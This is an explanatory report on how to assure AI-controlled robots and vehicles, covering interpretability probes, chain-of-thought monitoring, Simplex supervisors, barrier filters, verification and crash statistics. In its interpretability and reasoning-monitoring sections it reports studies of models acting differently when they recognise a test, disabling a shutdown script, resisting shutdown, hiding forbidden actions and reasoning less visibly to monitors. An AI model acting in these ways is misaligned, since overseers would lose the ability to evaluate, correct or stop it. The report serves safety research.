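Newer models can do more with less help. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of models and supporting software on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including handovers and tool use. The models had to work out positions from ordinary camera images, without a depth sensor or a separate vision model. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its Codex software, succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and solved 22 tasks at least once in three tries. The average over all nine was 27.3%. Each task used one fixed scene, so the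 scores don't show how well the programs would handle a rearranged table.

The robot's software rejected movements for which it could find no path and stopped those that stalled, but it couldn't detect when a movement went as commanded without achieving its purpose. Lyu and colleagues found such failures, along with misaligned or dropped objects and wrong judgements about whether a task was finished. They measured success with a hidden checker that had access to the true state of the simulated scene, but a robot in a kitchen has no such checker.

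The feedback that makes these systems successful also makes them harder to approve in advance, because a model that revises its program after every few movements doesn't produce a single plan for an inspector to sign off on. An automatic checker could examine each revision, but a person would have to keep reading throughout the task. There is usually time for an automatic check, since the median attempt by GPT-6 Astra took about eight minutes, including time spent waiting for the model.

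### Compared with VLAs

Fu and colleagues also compared their best system with three VLAs on 30 simulated tasks, changing either the positions of objects or the instruction. When objects swapped places, the programs succeeded about 20% of the time and π0.5, the strongest VLA, succeeded 25% of the time. When the instruction named a different object, the programs succeeded about 16% of the time and π0.5 less than 1%. The other two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, failed under both kinds of change.

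The programs' main advantage was therefore in following altered instructions, and neither approach was reliable enough for a kitchen. The VLAs in the comparison are also older than those now used in warehouses and factories.

These tasks mostly involve picking things up and putting them down, which suits a program because it can describe the movement as a few target positions. But a shirt changes shape with every touch, so a robot folding one has to adjust continuously. Fu and colleagues credit VLAs with impressive results on shirt folding and similar tasks, though their own tests include no such tasks. A program could call a VLA as one of its functions, much as planners already do in stacked systems. An inspector could then read every step up to the line that starts the VLA, but not how the VLA folds the shirt.

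## Using partial readings of a model as one kind of evidence

Nobody can yet fully explain how a VLA folds a shirt, and some interpretability researchers no longer expect complete explanations of large networks to arrive soon enough to matter. They would judge an incomplete tool by whether it performs a real safety task better than simpler tools. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which both invested heavily in seeking full understanding, have moved towards this view.

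### DeepMind tests its sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) then reports trying them on the practical task of detecting from a model's activations that a user wants help with something harmful. Unfamiliar wording makes this difficult. Some users disguise harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and some harmless requests look harmful, such as a request to count the words in an alarming text.

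The team trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, using 4,046 examples. It then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with disguises not found in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe could use every number in the residual stream, while the SAE probes could use only a few features. The team expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar requests because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

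The opposite happened. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one using about 20 features did well on new examples of the same kind but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary ones. Ordinary probes also got worse when they were given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction lacks information the task needs.

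The SAEs did help the team clean the data by showing that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences before the comparison because the ordinary probes might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without an SAE could identify such accidental patterns about as well.

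Some commenters questioned whether the test was fair. The researcher Sam Marks replied that even an SAE that perfectly separated activations into concepts might have lost, because the experiment really tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the labels came from people, so the SAE may have found the model's own, slightly different representation of harm. That would match the labels less well but could predict the model's behaviour better. For the kitchen arm, a feature for what the model treats as a hand might be more useful than a perfect detector of real hands.

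DeepMind's team had other reasons for its conclusion, including failed attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models. It stopped prioritizing SAE research, though it still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for.

### The pragmatic position

In December 2025 the team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). The team says near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, although it can't rule out that this would work with more time. In its view, a network has some readable structure that accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter. Researchers have made progress on the readable structure but little on the tail, and the team is willing to leave the tail unexplained or to limit its effects. That concession matters where a machine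 can hurt someone, because a quirk like the arm's reaction to red sleeves would probably be in the tail.

They want researchers to avoid fooling themselves by choosing a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Success on this task should make researchers more confident of reaching that goal. Their own SAE work lacked such a test. They measured how accurately an SAE with a given number of active features reconstructs activations, but didn't know how small the error had to be for the SAE to be useful. They also recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

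The main example is Anthropic's examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector for test recognition and subtracted it from the activations, after which the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Directions taken from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple vector.

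The researchers needed both kinds of evidence here. The behavioural tests alone would have made the model look well behaved, and the vector was useful only because there were tests to rerun. Nanda and colleagues also note that the vector might include concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it causes the bad actions instead of revealing them, though they think this is unlikely in this case. A robot's examiner could face the same problem. If an arm moved more carefully in anything that looked like a test bay, its test record would make it look safer than it was. An examiner who steered it away from that caution would have to show that the steering hadn't made it reckless.

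The podcast host Rob Wiblin introduced a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, by describing the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. That would be very useful for monitoring, but an examiner would need a much more complete reading to clear a machine on that evidence alone.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

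Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is concentrating on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

Reading a model's text may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants better monitors that read activations directly.

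Another reason to use partial readings is that there are now real incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted and what in the situation prompted the action. Someone investigating an injury caused by a robot would want to know the same things. A partial reading is better suited to this work than to clearing a model for use, because there is only one known action to explain.

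DeepMind's team changed course partly because its tools had performed worse than simpler ones, while Lindsey stresses how urgent the practical work has become. Anthropic's announcement is therefore weaker evidence than DeepMind's that full decomposition can't succeed.

### The case for continuing the long-term programme

In a comment on DeepMind's post, one researcher argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. Nanda and colleagues think this argument may be right, but disagree among themselves about how much weight to give it. They want some researchers to keep doing curiosity-driven work but believe that too many already prefer it. They suggest limiting exploratory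 projects to about two weeks, after which the researcher should check for progress and decide whether to continue.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the compromise combines the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but their methods are then judged against simpler ones that don't look inside. Methods are kept if they improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of DeepMind's post, asks how a researcher would notice that a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal. Nanda and colleagues do warn of this, giving the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly on its benchmark by catching only explicit admissions. They recommend regularly trying to break one's own tests, but the review finds this advice too vague about who should do so and when.

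testingthewaters goes back to what the field originally promised, which included anticipating problems in models that nobody had built yet. This is the most important objection for physical control. A proxy task can show that a tool finds a kind of fault that people already know about and can label. It can't show that a model has no other faults, and only something close to a full account of the model could do that from the inside. Goodfire's work on neurons, published almost a year after DeepMind's change of direction, shows that some researchers are still trying to produce one.

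### How a probe becomes a monitor

Probes did best in DeepMind's comparison, and they are cheap enough to run while a machine is working. Suppose engineers want an alarm for one fault in the kitchen arm: it is about to move at full speed although a hand is within reach. They collect recordings of the arm, label each movement as faulty or normal, and save the model's activations from just before it. If $x$ is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe gives it the score

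$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $w$ is a list of the same length and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both until the faulty examples score high and the normal ones low. The list $w$ is then a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. The probe becomes a monitor once the engineers choose a threshold $\theta$ and connect an alarm, or a brake, that triggers whenever $s(x) > \theta$.

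The engineers also have to decide where to read the activations. DeepMind's team got the most reliable results at layer 20 and generally did best by taking the maximum activation over all tokens in a request, so that a harmful phrase could affect the result wherever it appeared.

The labelled examples need as much care as the mathematics. Dangerous movements are rare, so engineers would have to stage many of them. If they staged them all in one laboratory, the probe might learn to detect the laboratory instead of the danger, much as a probe trained on DeepMind's uncleaned data might have learned to detect brackets.

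Even a good probe misses some faults and raises some false alarms. Lowering its threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on what happens when an alarm goes off. Slowing a kitchen arm for a second does little harm, while stopping a car on a motorway is itself dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to make this choice for a monitor that looks for models cheating on its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's count as a minimum because it may still miss some cheating.

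### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose the arm makes 100,000 movements a month and 10 of them are faulty. A monitor that catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on only 1% of normal movements sounds accurate. It would catch 9 of the 10 faults, but 1% of the 99,990 normal movements is about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. In general, if $p$ is the share of movements that are faulty, $t$ the share of faults that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of normal movements that set it off, then

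$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Because $p$ is so small, the result depends mostly on $f$. The engineers could raise the threshold, or they could keep it low and require a second monitor to agree before the alarm sounds. With invented but plausible figures, the results for one month would be:

| Arrangement | Faults caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
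|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, low threshold | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One monitor, high threshold | 6 | about 10 | 38% |
| Two monitors with low thresholds, both must agree | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

The pair of monitors catches more faults than the single strict one, with no more false alarms. This is the best argument for using a partial reading as one kind of evidence among several. But the figures apply to monitors that make their mistakes independently. Two probes trained on the same recordings would probably fail on the same scenes, so a second probe would add much less than a distance sensor, which has different weaknesses.

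The low threshold can also be useful by itself. If the alarm only marks recordings for a person to check later, that person has to check about 1,000 movements instead of 100,000, and those 1,000 include 9 of the 10 faults. But if every alarm stopped the arm, workers might start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

The catch rate is also hard to measure. If a monitor caught 9 of 10 faults in its first month, its true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. An inspector would need far more faults to narrow that range, and most of them would have to be staged.

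### Written reasoning as an audit record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text appeals to auditors because it is in ordinary language, it exists before the action, and the operator can store it without access to the model's weights. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. They call this opportunity fragile and warn that monitors will miss some misbehaviour. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards, and written reasoning could help with all three.

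A DeepMind team began one investigation by reading the model's written reasoning. In a simulated computer environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and was due to be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't obey that instruction and also finish the problems. The researchers tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else. The model then always complied, which confirmed the explanation. It may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

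Some robot and driving models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 and NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1, both from 2025, also write reasons before they move. If the kitchen arm's model wrote "A hand is close, so I will slow down", an accident investigator would have a record that an ordinary VLA doesn't provide. That record would at least suggest whether the model had detected the hand.

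Establishing whether the hand was the reason is harder. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates monitoring for influence (why a model did something) from monitoring for process (which steps it took or which topics it considered). An accident investigator mostly needs to know about influence, but a model can mention a hand that has no effect on what it does.

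Researchers can test whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a known influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25% of those cases. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result shows that sensible written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

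An investigator could test whether a robot's written reasoning affects its movement by editing the text. If the arm still slows when "A hand is close" is changed to "The path is clear" and the camera images stay the same, the original sentence didn't cause the slowing. It might still describe the real reason, because the images could have produced both the sentence and the slowing. In a VLA with an action expert, information from the images can reach the motors without passing through the written words. NVIDIA gave Alpamayo-R1 extra training to make its movements agree better with its stated reasons. This makes the stated reasons more useful for predicting the car's path, but agreement alone doesn't show that they caused the movement.

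### Models that write down less of their reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. This was reassuring because a model that can't easily control that text is less likely to produce a misleading record.

Later findings are less encouraging. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how different stages of development at OpenAI affect a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control its written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement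 learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The effect of initial training is particularly awkward because developers are trying to improve text prediction at that stage. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks every leading laboratory to publish its figures, as OpenAI has done.

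AISI reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at changing what that reasoning shows when asked. It adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Probes and other readings of activations would therefore have to improve considerably to make up for reasoning that no longer appears in the text.

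Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers criticised GPT-6 Astra in September for doing less of its reasoning in visible text. Developers had said they would watch for this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak and Balesni that asked developers to report such changes.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for reasoning $C$ and output $Y$ is

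$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty after. The method needs no labelled examples and no monitor. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this change.

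For a robot, this kind of training might produce text that reliably predicts what the arm will do next. "I will slow down" would score well if the arm then slowed, even though it gives no reason. Such a prediction would be enough for a monitor that has to stop a dangerous movement in time, but an accident investigator would still have to find out whether the arm slowed because of the hand.

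## Limiting and testing the machine from outside

Many safety engineers would stop a dangerous movement without needing to know what caused it. They limit what a controller can make the machine do, then test how often the whole system fails.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that in cars, drones and robots that contain large models, a separate mechanism should decide whether each action the model proposes reaches the motors. They call this separating capability from authority. They think full verification of a general-purpose model is a remote prospect, and for many open-ended tasks nobody can even state precisely what requirements the model would have to meet. They would therefore stop trying to make the model the part that people trust.

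They also point out that good results for a model don't show that the whole system is safe, because information can be lost or distorted between the sensors, the model and the motors. Explanations have the same limit, since even a perfect account of the kitchen arm's model wouldn't show whether the arm's brakes were worn.

### The case against tracing mechanisms

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, argues that trying to explain a model through its neurons and circuits is probably a mistake. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and people can't fully explain their own choices. Drivers often can't say why they picked one parking space over another, but other people still share the road with them.

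Their main argument is that a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built something far simpler. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation also tends to omit unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

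They add that the field has a poor record. A 2020 paper found that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network, so the maps couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla did one task, and the parts its researchers identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

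In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts answers sceptics of this kind and describes a more general version of their view, in which faithful explanations grow with the system until they are too complex to use. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token are some evidence for this.

But the compression argument is about explaining a whole model, and a single decision may need a much shorter explanation. About 100 neurons controlled the choice of verb in Llama 3.1 8B. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model reduced to one short formula, which led researchers to an unusual case where the model fails. Both results are newer than the commentary. Amodei also notes that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, and a low failure rate wouldn't meet that requirement.

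The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because even DeepMind's interpretability team is willing to leave a long tail of messy rules unexplained.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour looking inside a model through representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons, much as probes and steering vectors do. Their argument therefore supports partial readings of a model about as much as it supports limits from outside.

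### A simple supervisor over an untrusted controller

The standard way to separate capability from authority is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it so that they could try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a VLA;
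- a safe controller, which does much less but which engineers can analyse thoroughly;
- a monitor that decides which of them controls the machine.

In each control cycle, the monitor reads the sensors and calculates where the machine could be if it followed the untrusted controller a little longer. If the safe controller could still prevent an accident from there, the untrusted controller keeps going. If not, the monitor switches to the safe controller immediately, because one cycle later might be too late. The engineers have to prove that the safe controller works from every state in which the monitor might switch to it.

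For the kitchen arm, the safe controller might do nothing except brake. For a drone, Zheng and colleagues suggest hovering or aborting the flight. A second copy of the VLA would be a poor backup because copies share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains. The backup should use a different method or different sensors.

The great advantage of this arrangement is that it covers faults nobody knows about. If a red sleeve makes the arm speed up, the monitor detects an arm moving too fast near a person and stops it. No one has to find the neurons responsible or even suspect that sleeves are a problem. The monitor's decisions are also easy to explain, because it can log which limit the arm was about to break.

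Finding a safe controller for every situation is difficult. Stopping is usually safe for an arm on a counter, but it may not be if the arm is tipping boiling water out of a pan.

### A filter that slows the robot down

Switching controllers interrupts the task. A safety filter instead corrects the model's commands one at a time and, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes it, changes each command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is positive when the machine's state $x$ is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses this one to keep a robot's gripper at least a distance $r$ from a point $c$:

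$$h(x) = \lVert x - c \rVert^2 - r^2$$

If $u$ is the velocity the robot will carry out, the filter requires

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot u \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The left side is how fast $h$ changes. The condition lets $h$ shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If $h$ starts at $h_0$, after time $t$ it is at least $h_0 e^{-\gamma t}$, which is never negative, so the gripper never crosses the limit. The constant $\gamma$ sets how late the filter can start slowing the robot. If the model's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

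Here is an invented example. A robot on wheels carries a cup straight towards a person who is standing still. It moves at $v = 1$ m/s, its brakes can slow it by $a = 2$ m/s every second, and $\tau = 0.1$ seconds pass between a sensor reading and the brakes' response. Its stopping distance is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 \text{ m}$$

To stop the robot at least 0.2 m from the person, a Simplex monitor has to brake fully when the robot is 0.55 m away.

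A filter can start earlier and brake more gradually. Let $d$ be the distance to the person and set $h = d - 0.3$, where the extra 0.1 m allows for the delay. Because the robot approaches in a straight line, the condition becomes $v \le \gamma h$. With $\gamma = 2$ per second, and a model that keeps asking for 1 m/s, this happens:

| Distance to the person | $h$ | Fastest approach allowed | Speed the robot is given |
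|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.9 | 1.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.3 | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does nothing until the robot is 0.8 m away. It then slows the robot by at most $\gamma v$, or 2 m/s every second, which is the brakes' maximum. With $\gamma = 4$, the filter would not start until 0.55 m and would then need twice the braking the robot has. The mathematics would still look correct, but the robot would reach its limit too fast.

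A proof that the filter works also holds only if its assumptions about brakes, delays and walking speed are correct. If a heavy load halves the braking, the stopping distance grows to 0.6 m, and a robot whose monitor brakes at 0.55 m will run into the person. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, they cover 0.96 m in the 0.6 seconds the robot needs to stop, so the monitor has to brake at about 1.5 m.

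### Hazards that no filter has been given

The robot in the example also can't hand over the cup, because the filter holds it 0.3 m away. Useful robots have to touch things. *ProbeAct* places its barriers around spots where the robot has repeatedly failed, and it switches its filter off while the arm grasps and carries an object. Near people, engineers would need a different limit at that stage, such as a cap on speed and force.

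Like the program that checks plans, a filter relies on correct perception. Zheng and colleagues give the example of vision software that misses a pedestrian. A distance sensor independent of the model's cameras reduces this risk, and *Synergistic Simplex* extends the use of a simple backup from control to perception.

The hardest problem is that somebody has to specify the hazard. Suppose a hospital robot brings a patient the wrong medicine. It moves slowly, keeps its distance and puts the bottle down gently, so a filter against collisions wouldn't stop it. A rule that the barcode on the bottle must match the prescription would probably prevent most such errors, but someone has to think of the error before the hospital can add the rule. Knowing why the model chose a particular bottle could help catch mistakes that nobody has listed and that limits on movement would miss.

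Researchers are trying to make filters cover more hazards. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions work by Brunke and colleagues on limits that depend on what objects are, which might keep a full cup away from a laptop. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a barrier learned from data, for hazards that are difficult to write as a formula. In one test, a robot running without a filter always lifted a bag and spilled its contents. A learned barrier can be fast enough for a robot, since one version evaluates thousands of possible actions in 10 milliseconds. But it is a neural network, so the safety argument depends on a component that nobody can simply read and check.

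Frequent corrections can also cause problems. *Intervention-Robust VLA* warns that a filter may push the robot into situations that its training demonstrations never covered, where the VLA is less reliable. The paper's remedy is to train on more varied demonstrations. Because of this risk, anyone testing a filtered robot should test the VLA and the filter together.

### What formal verification can handle

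A test tries particular inputs. Formal verification tries to prove that a network $f$ behaves properly on every input in a set $X$:

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The leading tools push ranges through the network. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool does this for every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output. The ranges get too wide along the way, because this simple calculation ignores connections between neurons that share inputs. If the result is inconclusive, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and tries each one.

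*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Two people had built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so good verification tools are becoming much easier to build.

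The networks are still small compared with a VLA. The largest, an image classifier with 138 million weights, accounted for only 18 problems. The two networks in the benchmark for vision transformers had 68,000 and 76,000 weights, after its designers cut the number of layers and attention heads. A VLA backbone with 2 billion weights is more than 26,000 times larger than either.

The proofs also cover only small sets of inputs. For the vision transformers, the tools had to prove that the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. In a benchmark meant for indoor robots, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. These proofs rule out some strange failures on images almost identical to the original, but a picture of a hand in a new position falls outside the set. Nobody has a formula that picks out every possible picture of a hand, so nobody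 can state the property that the kitchen arm would need.

Verification is much more useful for small controllers. One set of problems for verification tools covers control tasks described by two to six numbers. The tools have to check a safety property over every state within fixed bounds, for networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Verifying small controllers suits Simplex well, because the safe controller is the part that needs the proof. Zheng and colleagues also cite researchers who verified a neural controller for emergency braking together with a model of the car.

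The tools' proofs can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, although the winner did so only once. Many tools also treat computer arithmetic as exact, but real chips round numbers, and the rounding can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

### What a clean test record shows

For a full-size model, most of the evidence has to come from trials. Suppose a machine fails with probability $p$ each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

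$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an arm makes $n$ movements without a fault, the 95% upper bound on its fault rate is about $3/n$. After 300 movements without a fault, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At 100,000 movements a month, that would be 1,000 faults a month. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million movements without a fault.

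Driverless taxis have driven enough miles for this kind of evidence to count. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 crashes instead of 58). An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

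The figures for single cities show why the number of miles matters. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of them, but the $3/n$ rule gives very different results:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

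In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers by this measure. In Austin, it is barely enough to show this. In Atlanta, the record on its own is compatible with a rate worse than the human one, although results from other cities make that unlikely.

The calculation also assumes that future driving resembles past driving. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on ordinary streets and excludes freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars in the data drove only on previously mapped urban roads. Waymo says its crash statistics aren't meant to establish whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release, and it relies on a separate safety case for that.

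Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in April and May 2026. Waymo issued a recall and kept its cars off freeways for a while before returning. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars then drove into a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard".

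This doesn't contradict the good record on city streets, because crash statistics can miss dangerous behavior until it hurts someone. Waymo says the incident on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so it wouldn't have appeared in those statistics.

The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Going by the $3/n$ rule, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without an incursion to show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 10,000 closed zones. Waymo's earlier corrections hadn't ended the incursions. Engineers who understood why the cars drove into closed zones could choose a better repair, but they would still have to test it.

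### What rules and standards accept as proof

California's general rules also rely on testing. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that manufacturers must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy light vehicles. For heavy vehicles, each figure is 500,000. These distances are too short to prove much about injuries. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on the injury-crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Testing can reveal a bad system, but other evidence is also needed to show that a system is good.

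The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, requires manufacturers and installers to identify hazards, reduce the risks and show that safety functions such as emergency stops are reliable enough. It doesn't require them to explain why the controller chose a movement. A vision-language-action model could therefore drive an industrial arm without anyone interpreting its weights, as long as the safety functions around it meet the standard.

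UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The developer has to explain its own reasoning, including how it will learn from incidents after release. The standard doesn't require an explanation for each decision the product makes or a particular number of test miles.

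In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, and they have been developing a more detailed specification, TS 22440. TR 5469 offers non-binding guidance. It treats explainability as one property that affects risk, and discusses placing conventional safety functions around an AI system that existing methods can't fully assess.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them. The agency asks for explanations that a pilot or other user can act on, information that helps developers and accident investigators understand the system's behaviour, and recorded data. The paper is also guidance, but its requests come closest to the kind of audit that interpretability researchers have in mind.

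The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically and to be transparent enough for their operators to interpret the output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them, but only for listed uses such as hiring and credit, so a robot is not covered just because it is a machine. As adopted in 2024, the Act was to cover AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

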